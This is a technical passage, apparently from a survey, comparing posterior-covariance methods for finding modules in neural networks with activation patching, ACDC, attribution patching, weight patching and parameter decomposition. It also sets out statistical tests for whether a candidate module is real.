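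A small example from the same study shows that even a full covariance matrix could miss this. Suppose a network computes a + b − ab and training gives a = b = 1. Setting either weight to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero makes it 0, so each weight fully backs up the other. If u and v are the changes in a and b, the squared error is u²v². This is the cross-shaped loss discussed earlier, so the two weights have zero covariance, whereas two weights that are only added together have a strong negative correlation. Raw covariance can therefore reveal parts that share a job, but may miss a part that takes over only when another fails.

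Ji and colleagues also moved all eight heads at once. This comes closest to measuring covariance between components, because the estimated learning coefficient of the group equals the sum of the separate estimates if the loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each head. In the quadratic approximation, any coupling between heads makes the group's estimate smaller than this sum. The table compares the difference with the ablation results at the three points in training where both are available.

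| Training step | Group estimate below the sum by | Joint ablation effect | Sum of separate effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1.7% | 1.38 | −0.08 |
| 32,000 | 2.1% | 2.80 | 0.08 |
| 143,000 | 5.8% | 1.56 | 1.33 |

Only the final gap is clearly larger than the sampling error. It shows that the heads' weights are coupled, but the coupling was strongest when the ablation effects were closest to additive. At step 32,000, when the heads compensated for one another most, the gap was barely detectable. Three points aren't enough to establish a pattern, but they don't support the idea that coupled weights identify redundant heads. On natural text, the gap was under 1% at all three points and within the sampling error.

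The final gap can also be used to estimate the size of the individual correlations. At the settings used here, the loss narrows the distribution of the weights only slightly, so the gap is roughly the sum of the squared correlations over all pairs of weights in different heads. Each head has about 2.1 million weights, which makes about 120 trillion such pairs. If quadratic coupling explains the whole gap of 0.24, the root-mean-square correlation is about 4 × 10⁻⁸. No feasible number of samples would reveal correlations that small one pair at a time, so they can be detected only through a quantity that pools them.

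The effect also depends on the kind of ablation. In a separate test of the fully trained model on artificial strings, setting the outputs of all eight heads to zero lowered the score difference by 1.78, but replacing them with their averages at each position lowered it by only 0.14. Most of what the heads contribute on these strings is therefore the same for every string. On natural text the reductions were closer, at 2.28 for zeroing and 1.69 for averaging.

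### Interactions between pairs of components

To study pairs of components, Ji and colleagues multiplied the outputs of a and b by 1 + g_a and 1 + g_b and measured how the predictions changed. The interaction curvature N_ab measures the part of the response that appears only when both outputs change and that neither component's own response could produce. If the two effects on the output scores just add together, the components don't interact in this sense.

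They compared N_ab with the non-additive part of joint ablation, which is the effect of removing both components minus the effects of removing each alone. From this they subtracted the amount expected if the output scores responded linearly, because divergence isn't exactly additive even then. They chose 43 pairs from the circuit, 28 of them pairs of first-layer heads, and 43 control pairs with the same component types and the same separation between layers.

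Over training, the median correlation between the two measures was 0.14 to 0.16 for the circuit pairs on three new sets of strings, compared with about 0.05 for the controls. These figures are adjusted for the loss, the training step, and the separate and shared curvature of the two components. Without the adjustment, the correlations for the circuit pairs were between 0.44 and 0.56, so most of the raw association came from those factors. The remaining association is probably real, since it stayed positive on every set of strings and after removing all pairs involving any one component. But it is weak, since a correlation of 0.16 accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the ranks.

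The correlations are also calculated for each pair separately over training. They show whether a pair interacts more under ablation when its interaction curvature rises, but not whether pairs in the circuit have higher interaction curvature than other pairs, which is the comparison needed to find a module.

It would also be a mistake to read N_ab as a covariance. In the Gaussian approximation, the covariance of two gains depends on the entry of the Fisher matrix that pairs them, F_ab, and is about −τr⁴F_ab for small τ. Interaction curvature leaves this entry out, and the analysis controls for it. Ji and colleagues construct an example in which the divergence is

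log cosh g_a + log cosh g_b + log cosh(κ g_a g_b).

As with the cross-shaped loss, the two gains have zero covariance, and here this holds for every κ. But N_ab is κ², and the extra effect of removing both components is log cosh κ, which is 0 when κ = 0 and about 1.3 when κ = 2. Interaction curvature can therefore detect dependence that covariance misses, so the fact that it is associated with joint ablation isn't evidence that covariance would be too.

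The missing experiment would probably take fairly little compute. Researchers could scale each of the 144 components slightly and record the change in predictions, which would give F_ab for all 10,296 pairs. They could then invert τF + I/r² to get a covariance matrix of the components' gains, and check whether clustering it recovers the 26 components of the circuit or the stages within it.

### Coupling between neighbouring layers

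Lee (2026), in *A preference for local interaction between layers emerges during training*, studied coupling between whole layers. Lee trained 512 networks with each of two optimizers, AdamW and SGLD, to add two numbers modulo 113. Each network has five layers of weights. Lee used SGLD for training, with weight decay pulling the weights toward zero instead of toward trained values, so the samples don't come from a localized posterior.

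At many points in training, Lee copied a network and pushed one layer of the copy over 32 updates. The push mainly weakened the part of the layer's weight matrix with the largest singular value. Lee then trained the copy and the original side by side and measured how much the other layers changed, relative to the pushed one. The table gives the share of networks in which neighbouring layers responded most on average, layers two apart less, and layers three apart least. It omits the first layer, whose input is fixed.

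| Time after the first push | AdamW, early | AdamW, late | SGLD, early | SGLD, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 23.2% | 97.5% | 39.3% | 82.4% |
| 511 steps | 30.3% | 99.6% | 26.1% | 92.1% |

"Early" means up to step 15,000 and "late" means from step 60,000. The 92.1% figure covers only 165 of the 512 SGLD networks because Lee had to discard runs in which training accuracy collapsed.

The order is consistent, but the differences are modest. In the AdamW networks, layers 2 and 4 had a mutual response of 6.42% after 511 steps, more than twice the 3.10% of neighbouring layers 4 and 5. Layer 5 responds weakly to every other layer, which exaggerates the effect of distance in the averages. After correcting for each layer's overall strength, neighbours still responded more than layers two apart in 99.4% of the AdamW networks and 72.7% of the SGLD networks, compared with about half by chance.

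These responses have a direct link to the Fisher matrix. If the weights of layer i change by ΔW_i, the gradient for layer j changes by approximately

F_ji ΔW_i,

where F_ji is the block of the Fisher matrix that pairs the two layers. The part this leaves out was at most 2% as large in the AdamW networks and 5–16% as large in the SGLD networks. The response after one step therefore measures F_ji along one direction in each layer. In the Gaussian approximation, the same block, multiplied by nβ, links the two layers in the precision matrix. The response after 511 steps is more like a covariance because it includes effects that pass through other layers, although the networks need not have reached equilibrium.

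Lee used partial correlations to separate direct links between layers from indirect ones. The calculation starts with how a push on each layer changes the output scores on the training examples. The similarity between two layers' changes is their cosine, weighted by the Fisher matrix of the output probabilities. Inverting the 4 × 4 matrix of these cosines for layers 2 to 5 gives the partial correlations.

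In the AdamW networks late in training, the cosines fell slowly with distance between layers, from an average of 0.91 for neighbours to 0.77 for layers 2 and 5. The partial correlations fell much faster. They were 0.18 to 0.94 for neighbours, −0.12 for layers 2 and 4, and indistinguishable from zero for the other two pairs. Layers 2 and 5 are alike almost entirely because of the layers between them, and multiplying the cosines of neighbouring layers from 2 to 5 gives 0.76, very close to the measured 0.77. In the SGLD networks, the partial correlations were 0.06 to 0.19 for neighbours and 0.01 to 0.04 for the other pairs. All of these cosines and partial correlations measure how changes in output scores vary across examples, not how weights vary together across posterior samples.

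The coupling is also confined to a few directions. When Lee pushed each layer along a random pattern instead, the cosines were at most 0.03 for every pair of layers. Neighbouring layers are coupled because the strongest output pattern of one layer tends to become the strongest input pattern of the next. The signal then depends on the product of the two patterns' strengths, just as it depends on ab in the toy network with two weights in series.

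These results don't show that the layers are functional modules. In 14 of the AdamW networks, test accuracy never rose above 3%, so they had memorized the training examples without learning to add. All 14 still showed the full order by distance late in training. In a network that does learn addition, a functional module might well span several layers, for example if each wave frequency had its own module. Grouping weights by layer would then split every module.

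Lee's result suggests a control for any method that groups components by how strongly their weights are coupled. Components in adjacent layers may be coupled regardless of what they compute, so a candidate module should have stronger coupling than other sets of components with the same spacing between layers. Ji and colleagues matched their control pairs for layer separation, which meets this requirement.

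## Comparison with activation-based and gradient-based circuit discovery

Most researchers who look for circuits change activations, the numbers a network computes on a particular input, or use gradients to estimate what such changes would do. Ji and colleagues, for example, found the bracket circuit in Pythia-1B by intervening on activations. These methods are the main alternatives to posterior covariance and, unlike it, don't involve sampling weights. Some of their weaknesses have become clear only recently.

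### Activation patching and automated circuit discovery

Activation patching needs a clean input on which the model shows some behaviour, a contrasting input on which it doesn't, and a metric M, which is a number computed from the output. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, use a copying task. The clean input has five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, so the model should predict the target. In the contrasting input, other random words replace the repeated five, which leaves nothing to copy. The procedure is:

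1. Run the model on both inputs and store the activations.
2. Run it on the clean input again, but replace one component's activation with its value from the contrasting run. Let everything after it recompute.
3. Record how much M changes.

Barez and colleagues define a component's importance as M on the clean run minus M on the patched run. Some researchers replace the component's activation with zero or an average activation, which makes patching the same as ablation.

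Patching can distinguish parts in series from parts in parallel, which the Gaussian formula for weight covariance can't do. Patching also works in the other direction, by putting a clean activation into the contrasting run to see whether it restores the behaviour. The two tests can disagree when a behaviour needs two separate signals, because removing either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one may have no effect.

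ACDC, a standard method for automated circuit discovery, repeats this test over edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another. Starting with all edges in place, it replaces the signal along one edge with its value from the contrasting run and permanently deletes the edge if the predictions change by less than a threshold. The remaining edges form a directed graph. In Pythia-1.4b, the largest model that Makou and colleagues studied, ACDC kept about 2.8% of 80,581 edges. Extracting 75 circuits from five Pythia models took about 736 GPU-hours.

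*IBCircuit* (2026) objects that patching treats components as independent and can replace activations with ones unlike any the model normally produces. Posterior samples avoid the second problem if the sampling chain stays close to the trained weights, but many chains don't.

### Estimating the effects from gradients

Patching needs a separate run of the model for each component, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out. Attribution patching replaces all these runs with one estimate. If patching would change a component's activation by δ, the estimated change in the metric is

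∇M · δ,

where ∇M is the gradient of the metric with respect to that activation. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) gives the cost as two forward passes and one backward pass, which is enough to score every component.

Attribution patching's estimate can be badly wrong when the network's response is nonlinear. Suppose an attention head puts a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−a)) on the right token, where a is a score that an earlier component produces, and this weight is the metric. If a is 4 on the clean input and −4 on the contrasting one, patching lowers the weight from 0.98 to 0.02, a change of −0.96. The gradient at a = 4 is only 0.018, so attribution patching predicts a change of 0.018 × (−8) ≈ −0.14. The estimate is almost seven times too small because the head's attention is already close to its maximum, where small changes in the score make little difference.

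The integrated-gradients version averages the gradient along the path between the two activations. In this example, averaging over ten evenly spaced points gives 0.121, and multiplying by −8 gives −0.96, which is correct. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, instead propose adding the second-order term ½δᵀHδ, where H is the Hessian of the metric with respect to the activation, not the weights. Here that gives −0.69, which is better but still too small in magnitude. They also split the path into several steps and correct each one.

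Zhang and Wang measured the errors in estimated effects for the five components with the largest true effects in each of 14 combinations of model and task. The average error of plain attribution patching ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of true effects. On a task in GPT-2 where the model must work out which of two people receives something, the error was 18%. Five corrected steps reduced it to 3.0%, and integrated gradients to 3.3%. One head in this circuit had the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution patching ranked it 27th because its estimate was 4.4 times too small. Keeping only the top 20 heads would have excluded it. Corrections helped less on factual recall in Pythia-410M, where the error was 69% and no correction brought it below 63%.

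Makou and colleagues compared ACDC with a version of integrated gradients that scores edges. In the four larger models, the ACDC circuits copied the right word 88–96% of the time, while gradient-based circuits of the same size did so 2–15% of the time. The gradient method needed two to five times as many edges to recover half of the model's accuracy. It scores each edge separately, so the edges it keeps may not connect into a working circuit. The gap may be partly specific to the copying task, since the gradient method does better on other tasks and one variant has the best average score on a standard benchmark for these methods.

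### Different circuits for the same computation

Makou and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether different circuits mean different mechanisms. They divided words into four bands by how common they are in the training data, then used ACDC to extract a circuit for each band and for a mixture of bands. The circuits looked specialized, because rare words had larger circuits in the four larger models, and two circuits from the same band shared more edges than two from different bands.

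However, the differences had almost no effect on what the circuits could do. Edges that appeared in only one condition did nothing by themselves. When the researchers added them to the edges shared by all five conditions, they helped on the other conditions 81–97% as much as on the condition they came from. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three conditions were enough for nearly all of the full circuit's accuracy. As a check, the researchers ran the same procedure on small transformers trained to follow two rules that used different components, and it detected the difference.

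Repeating the extraction within one band also gave different circuits. In Pythia-1.4b, two such circuits shared only about 38% of their combined edges, yet they worked equally well on each other's test data. The network probably has several routes for the same information, and small differences in the data determine which ones ACDC deletes. A candidate module from posterior covariance could therefore overlap poorly with an ACDC circuit even if both were right. A fairer comparison would repeat the extraction several times and use the edges that appear in most of the resulting circuits.

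A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on how researchers test it. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, including connections that the discovery method deleted. In Pythia-1.4b, testing the edges shared by all conditions this way gave an accuracy 85 percentage points higher than keeping only those edges. Groups of heads found from susceptibilities have no edges, so testing them by keeping whole heads would be the more lenient of these two tests.

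Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, found input-dependent circuits that may reflect real differences. He scored every edge of the language model gemma-2-2b on 64 kinds of addition problem, defined by the number of digits in each operand. The scores fell into about five families, such as problems with a longer first number and problems with a longer second number. Swapping the two lengths also changed the model's accuracy by more than 20% in some cases. But given the copying results, it would be worth checking whether each family's circuit does worse on the other families' problems.

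### What single patches miss

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, identify a more basic limit. Suppose component A feeds component B, and summarize their outputs by two numbers, a and b. Patching A makes B recompute, say to b = ma + c. Patching B leaves A at its original value a₀. All single patches therefore fall on two lines, and the term

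(a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

is zero on both. Adding any multiple of it to a theory of the circuit leaves every predicted single-patch result unchanged, although it changes what happens when both components change.

The number of such hidden terms grows quickly with the number of components. For two components, a cubic polynomial has ten coefficients, and single patches can determine at most seven combinations of them, leaving at least 30% undetermined. For five components, it has 56 coefficients, and single patches can determine at most 16 combinations, leaving at least 71.4% undetermined. These figures apply to perfectly linear connections. In 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two larger models, single patches could in principle detect every cubic term, but often only weakly. In 171 runs, this particular term was more than ten times larger in mean square when the researchers patched both components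 at once.

They then measured an interaction directly in GPT-2 small, on prompts like the one in which John gives a drink to Mary. An earlier set of heads suppresses the repeated name, and later heads copy the remaining one to the output. If Y(u, v) is the metric with an earlier head set to u and a later head set to v, and 0 stands for the original output, the interaction is

Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0).

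In the median run, the interaction averaged only 2.62% of the later head's typical effect across the tested settings, though the largest single value was typically 17.4%. A preregistered repeat on 24 new prompts also found small interactions. Kadu and colleagues fixed the later head's output by hand, so the test leaves out the main way the earlier heads influence it. Interactions aren't always small, since the joint effect of the eight first-layer heads of Pythia-1B was far larger than the sum of their separate effects.

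Measuring interactions by ablation takes a lot of compute when there are many components. For the 144 components of Pythia-1B, testing every pair takes 10,296 joint ablations for each batch of inputs. A single sampling run that varies all the components at once gives a covariance for every pair, but with sampling error. With 400 independent draws, around 470 pairs would have correlations above 0.1 in absolute value even if all the components were unrelated.

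Sampling also saves less computation than it seems to. If successive draws are as correlated as those of Baker and colleagues, 400 independent draws take about 5,000 steps. Each step includes a backward pass, so the total is equivalent to roughly 15,000 forward passes. Summarizing each component by the rise in loss when only that component takes its sampled weights would add 144 passes per independent draw, or 57,600 in all. Sampling one multiplier per component instead of its weights would avoid these extra passes. Sampling has a clearer advantage for finer parts, such as the edges of Pythia-1.4b, which form 3.2 billion pairs, too many to ablate one by one.

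### Patching weights instead of activations

In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) intervene on weights directly. Their method needs two models with the same architecture, such as a base language model and a version trained to follow instructions. They give both models the same input, copy one component's weights from the trained version into the base model, and measure how much this reduces the difference between the models. They measure that difference by how closely an internal activation points in a direction associated with the instruction.

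For comparison, Sun and colleagues also copied activations between the same two models. On a task that requires an answer in capital letters, activation patching mainly picked out attention heads in the middle layers of Llama-3.2-3B. Weight patching picked out individual MLP neurons in earlier layers, and the two lists overlapped little. Sun and colleagues explain that the neurons are the source of the instruction signal, while the heads collect it and route it onward. A head's activation already contains whatever earlier layers contributed, so activation patching attributes those contributions to the head.

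Further tests support this. Ablating a few of the heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring them in the base model recovered little, while restoring the early neurons recovered much more. Across six tasks, the neurons found by tracing what supplies the 20 most important heads matched the weight-patching list by 35% on average, and by an average of 54% for the best-matching head.

Part of the contrast may arise because weight patching copies one component at a time. Suppose the toy network that computes ab has a = b = 0 in the base model and a = b = 1 in the trained one. Copying either weight alone leaves the output at zero, so weight patching would find no source. It would also miss a routing head whose new weights matter only once the signal is present. Posterior covariance is not biased toward sources in this way, because the loss can constrain routing weights just as strongly. Nobody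 seems to have checked whether posterior covariance groups a source with the heads that route its signal.

Exact weight patching is slow for small components. Testing every neuron took about 25 hours for the 3-billion-parameter model and 20 days for one with 13 billion parameters. A gradient estimate took 6 seconds for the smaller model and 28 seconds for the larger one, but it agreed with the exact method on only 80% and 49% of the top 1,000 neurons, respectively.

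### Parameter decomposition

Parameter decomposition is the closest rival to posterior covariance. It also looks for parts among the weights, and it doesn't need a behaviour chosen in advance. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, scaled it up to a full language model with four layers and 67 million weights. Their team includes Oliver Clive-Griffin and Lee Sharkey at Goodfire, an interpretability company. The method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

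W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ,

where subcomponent c reads the activations along one direction, V_c, and writes along another, U_c. A second network predicts how important each subcomponent is for each token, as a number g between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies the subcomponent by some number between g and 1. If g is 0, it must be possible to remove the subcomponent partly or completely without changing the predictions. If g is 1, it stays as it is.

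Training minimizes a weighted sum of five terms:

1. the change in predictions when an adversary chooses the multipliers to do as much damage as possible;
2. the change in predictions under random multipliers;
3. the total importance, so that each token needs few subcomponents;
4. an extra penalty on subcomponents that matter for many tokens, which discourages merging unrelated ones;
5. the size of whatever the sum leaves out of the original matrix.

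The first two terms require the unimportant subcomponents to be removable in any combination. Removing them all at once would be a weaker test, because two large errors might cancel. An unimportant subcomponent is therefore a direction that stays flat for one particular input, even under large weight changes. The posterior covariance instead averages over the whole dataset.

Subcomponents can overlap, since each weight is the sum of contributions from all the subcomponents of its matrix. A matrix can also have more subcomponents than rows or columns. The method can therefore describe circuits in superposition.

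The language model's 24 matrices gave about 10,000 subcomponents in use, with an average of 205 needed per token. Most subcomponents are active on a recognizable kind of text. In the second layer, the subcomponents of the matrices that control attention were spread across several heads. One pair made several heads attend to recent tokens. Removing the query half greatly reduced this attention, while removing other query subcomponents had little effect. If this is typical, the attention head is often the wrong unit, which is a problem for the susceptibility experiments because they treat heads as components.

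The number of subcomponents in regular use doesn't seem to be an artefact of the settings. It stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number available from half to four times the original. For transcoders, which replace MLP layers with sparse sets of learned features, the number in use grew with the number available. Parameter decomposition needed fewer active parts than transcoders for the same loss when each method used its usual training objective, but not when both used the same one.

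The decomposition is far from complete. Using only the subcomponents it marks as important raised the loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original model had reached after about a tenth of its training. An adversary choosing the multipliers could also still produce a divergence from the original predictions of 0.83 with 20 steps and 25 with 160. Bushnaq and colleagues note that setting all 24 matrices to zero gives about 67. They argue that complete robustness wouldn't be desirable, but at 160 steps the subcomponents marked as unimportant clearly matter together.

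A subcomponent belongs to a single matrix, so a module that spans several layers has to be assembled from many subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues proposed a clustering method for this but rarely used it. Posterior covariance might help. A researcher could sample one multiplier for each of the 10,000 subcomponents and group the subcomponents whose multipliers vary together. That would give about 50 million pairs, far fewer than for raw weights, and the multipliers would already have some functional meaning.

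### The methods side by side

| Method | Chosen in advance | Result | Main cost | Direction of influence | Causal evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Clean input, contrasting input, metric | Effect of each component | One forward pass per component | From the component to the output | Yes, for those inputs and replacements |
| ACDC | The same, plus a threshold | Directed graph of edges | At least one pass per edge | Yes | Yes, but other graphs may work equally well |
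| Attribution patching | Clean input, contrasting input, metric | Estimated effect of each component | Two forward passes and one backward | From the component to the output | An estimate, sometimes a poor one |
| Weight patching | A second model and a measure of the ability | Effect of each component's weights | One run per component, or a gradient estimate | From the weights to the measure | Yes, for differences between the two models |
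| Parameter decomposition | Dataset and training settings | Overlapping subcomponents, and the tokens that need them | Training the decomposition | Only with further analysis | Partly, since training tests ablations |
| Posterior covariance | Dataset, nβ, γ, quantities to correlate | A symmetric matrix over all pairs | Thousands of sampling steps | No | No, it needs a separate intervention |

The covariance doesn't give the direction of an interaction between two heads, but if they are in different layers we already know which comes first, because information in a transformer flows from earlier layers to later ones. However, the covariance can't show whether the earlier head affects the later one at all, since the two may only be compensating for each other's errors.

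Posterior covariance cannot easily replace causal evidence. Sampling perturbs the weights at random, and these perturbations do cause the resulting changes in loss. But two weights covary because the sampler visits low-loss combinations more often, not because changing one weight changes the other. The covariance can help researchers choose which parts to ablate together, but it can't reliably predict the result.

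No published study appears to have compared the modules that posterior covariance and one of these methods find in the same model. The closest comparisons are the partial match between token clusters and sparse-autoencoder features, from two different models, and the comparison of curvature with ablation in Pythia-1B. The copying task would be a good first test. Makou and colleagues have already extracted circuits for it from Pythia-410m and Pythia-1.4b, and the circuits' shared edges contain a high proportion of induction heads. Sampling every head in those two models would cost about $7,000 by Baker and colleagues' estimates. If heads that respond alike belonged to the shared circuit more often than other heads of the same type in the same layers, that would be the first direct evidence that the two approaches find the same structure.

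## Checking whether a candidate module is real

The covariances used to find a candidate module can't confirm that it is real, because architecture, symmetry and sampling noise also produce groups of weights. The checks below first examine the grouping, then turn to evidence that doesn't depend on it.

### A test procedure

Before testing, researchers should write down the group's members and proposed function, choose thresholds for failure, and set aside some inputs. The steps are then:

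1. Repeat the grouping with separate sampling chains, after the usual convergence checks, and with several values of γ and nβ. The candidate fails if its members change about as much as they would under random regrouping.
2. Repeat the grouping on null models, such as samples drawn without the loss gradient and an untrained network of the same shape. The candidate fails if the same group, or others just as distinct, appear there.
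3. Repeat the grouping on networks trained from other random seeds. If most of them have no matching group, the candidate fails as a general finding.
4. Ablate the whole group, and compare the damage on inputs that need the proposed function with the damage on other inputs. The candidate fails if other inputs suffer as much, or if random groups with the same number of components in each layer do as much damage.
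5. Ablate the members separately, in subsets, and together with outside components. The candidate fails if the members interact no more with each other than with the rest of the network.
6. Predict which of the reserved inputs the ablation will harm, then check. The candidate fails if the original loss on each input predicts the harm equally well.

There is little point in ablating a candidate that fails step 1 or 2.

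In step 1, the loss deserves as much attention as γ and nβ. Ji and colleagues changed the loss for 18 components of Pythia-1B so that it depended only on the relative probabilities of the four closing brackets. On natural text, the median estimate of the learning coefficient fell to 0.06% of its original value. The new ranking of the components had a correlation of 0.81 with the old one, whereas changing the sampler settings had barely changed the ranking.

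Step 3 requires matching components across networks by something other than their covariances, such as attention patterns. A module that doesn't appear in the other networks may still be real in the network where it was found, because networks can solve the same task in different ways. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) trained three small transformers to add and subtract modulo 10. All three learned the task perfectly, but only one clearly stored the requested operation in a compact form that an intervention could override.

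For step 4, Quirke measures selectivity as the damage on the target kind of prompt minus the largest damage on any other kind. In the language model Qwen2.5-7B, ablating five heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875 nats on time arithmetic and by at most 0.486 on anything else, a selectivity of 1.389. In Mistral-7B, the five heads chosen for ordinary arithmetic failed this test, because ablating them lowered the log-probability by 0.951 nats on arithmetic and by 0.953 on another kind of prompt.

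The comparison with random groups would be easy for the induction circuit that Baker and colleagues recovered. The circuit has three of the eight heads in the first layer and two of the eight in the second. Only 56 × 28 = 1,568 groups have the same number of heads in each layer, so researchers could ablate every one. If removing the circuit harmed performance on repeated sequences more than removing any other group did, the p-value would be 1/1,568, or about 0.0006.

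Step 5 is for groups whose members compensate for each other, such as the eight first-layer heads of Pythia-1B. At training step 32,000, their separate effects added up to almost nothing. Ji and colleagues found that even the absolute values of these effects add up to only about a sixth of the joint effect, so cancellation between positive and negative effects doesn't explain the small sum. Quirke ablated all 31 subsets of a group of five components. Twenty components have over a million subsets, so larger groups require a sample.

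The reserved inputs in step 6 should include a different kind of text, because curvature agreed with ablation much better on artificial bracket strings than on natural text.

### Scoring agreement between two groupings

Steps 1 to 3 require a measure of how well two groupings agree. Suppose researchers plant two groups of ten among 20 components, and a method recovers them with one member of each group misplaced. The 20 components form 190 pairs:

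| | Together in the recovered groups | Apart in the recovered groups |
|---|---|---|
| Together in the planted groups | 72 | 18 |
| Apart in the planted groups | 18 | 82 |

The two groupings agree on 72 + 82 = 154 pairs, or 81%. This fraction is called the Rand index, and it flatters the method, because a random split into two tens would agree on about 50% of pairs. The adjusted Rand index corrects for chance. It uses the number of pairs that are together in both groupings:

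(observed − expected) / (maximum − expected).

Each grouping puts 90 pairs together, so the maximum is 90, and random groupings of these sizes average 90 × 90/190 ≈ 42.6. The score is (72 − 42.6)/(90 − 42.6) = 0.62, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 matches the random average.

A permutation test shows how often a random grouping would match the planted groups at least as well as the recovered one does. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten components out of 20, and 202 of them match at least this well (two exactly, and 200 with one member of each group misplaced). The p-value is therefore 202/184,756, or about 0.001. For larger problems, a few thousand random shuffles of the labels are enough.

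Shuffling all the labels can give a misleading result if the groups follow the architecture. Suppose there are two layers of ten components each, and each planted group has eight members from one layer and two from the other. A method that just returned the two layers would score 0.32, with a p-value of 0.02. Shuffling labels only within each layer fixes this. The layer-based grouping then stays unchanged, so every shuffle scores the same and the p-value is 1.

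The adjusted Rand index also assumes that each component belongs to exactly one group, so a head that belongs to two modules will count as an error wherever the method puts it.

### Networks with known answers

Planted groups require a network whose structure is known, and one way to get such a network is to compile it. A compiler translates a short program, such as one that counts tokens, directly into transformer weights, so the programmer knows which head or MLP layer carries out each step. But most of the resulting weights are zero, and two zero weights in series give the cross-shaped loss w₁²w₂². A covariance method could therefore miss their coupling for a reason that matters less in a trained network.

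Another way is to train a network to follow a given circuit. During training, researchers replace a component's activation on one input with its activation on another, and penalize the network if its output differs from what the circuit predicts. A stricter version also swaps activations outside the circuit and penalizes any change in the output. Gradient descent sets these weights, so they should look more like those of an ordinary network. But the penalties only constrain how activations affect the output, so the weights that implement two separate steps of the circuit might still covary.

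Researchers can also train a network to be modular. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) used reinforcement learning to train small networks to move through grid worlds. They gave each neuron a position, penalized long connections more than short ones, and periodically rearranged the neurons to shorten the important connections. The networks developed separate modules for movement along each axis.

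To detect the modules, Soligo and colleagues grouped neurons with the Louvain algorithm, a relative of Leiden, and then merged neighbouring groups as long as this increased the sum of two scores. The first score, isolation, is the share of a group's connection strength that stays inside the group. The second is the adjusted Rand index, which measures how well the grouping agrees with one based on correlated activations. Merging raised isolation by 17% and the agreement with activations by 34% on average. Someone testing posterior covariance could use the same index but replace the activation-based grouping with one based on covariances.

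Setting all of a module's weights to −50 effectively disables it, and this test confirmed the modules' functions. In one network, disabling a module reduced forward and backward moves by 83%, and in another it reduced up and down moves by 95%. In a network with a weaker penalty, disabling one module cut up and down moves by 91%, but disabling the other cut left and right moves by only 42%.

Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, offer a test bed with a more exact answer. Their network has three hidden layers of 32 neurons and must compute four unrelated functions, each of a different input. If they added noise that grew with each neuron's activity during training, the network developed four separate channels. For each layer, they compared the neurons' incoming connections and computed

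I − D⁻¹S,

where S is the matrix of similarities between neurons and D is a diagonal matrix of its row sums. Each fully separate group contributes one eigenvalue of zero, so four eigenvalues near zero followed by a large gap indicate four modules. The size of the gap, called the eigengap, measures how clear the separation is.

A harder version of the task mixes two of the inputs before applying the functions. The network trained on it had three groups in its first layer and four in the later ones, so it could be used to test whether a method can follow modules that change between layers.

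A method that works on these networks may not work on ordinary ones. The channels in Qian and colleagues' network are close to the ideal case for the factorization argument. The squared error is a sum over the four outputs, so if the channels are fully separate and the missing connections stay at zero, the covariance between channels must be zero. The modules that Soligo and colleagues found are also easy to see in the weights alone. By the time these modules emerged, the networks had lost about 90% or more of their weights, and success rates had fallen by 1% to 13%.

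Ordinary training doesn't seem to produce such modules. Without noise, or with noise of constant size, Qian and colleagues' network learned the same four functions but mixed the inputs in its early layers and separated them again later. There are many more ways to mix and separate the inputs than to keep the channels apart. Even with a penalty designed to encourage modules, the number of training examples required grew exponentially with the number of functions. The two versions of this network would make a useful test, since a good method should find four groups of neurons in the modular version but not in the ordinary one.

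The details of training can matter even when two test networks are meant to show the same behaviour. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) studies models that researchers deliberately train to have a known behaviour, and reports that their interpretability depends strongly on the training method.

### Naming what a module does

A group can pass all six steps and still be named for the wrong function. Quirke tested for this error in attention heads from three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using four kinds of evidence. Ablating a head should damage one kind of task more than others. A simple classifier should be able to identify the task from the head's activation. After ablation, restoring the original activation in the same prompt should repair the damage. The strictest test is to move the activation to a different prompt. If a head carries the instruction to add, its activation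 from an addition prompt should make the model add even when the new prompt asks for subtraction.

In one of Qwen's five time-arithmetic heads, restoring the activation over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Moving the activation from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the first prompt's answer by 1.21 nats. The increase was 1.34 nats when both prompts asked for the same operation, so the activation evidently carried general information about the first prompt, not an instruction to add.

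All eight heads and groups of heads that passed the repair test over the prompt failed the transfer test. Quirke ran the transfer test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and the test may not be sensitive enough. In Qwen, a known task direction raised the success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt didn't specify the task, but had no effect when the prompt contained an explicit instruction to do the opposite. So the heads may still carry a task instruction despite failing the test.

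A module's name should describe only what the tests support. "Heads needed for time arithmetic" describes an ablation result, whereas "heads that select addition" implies that a transfer would succeed. A grouping based on susceptibilities supports only a name like "heads that respond alike to repeated sequences". The name "induction heads" is based on other evidence, including an experiment in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that replaced the heads' attention patterns with idealized ones.

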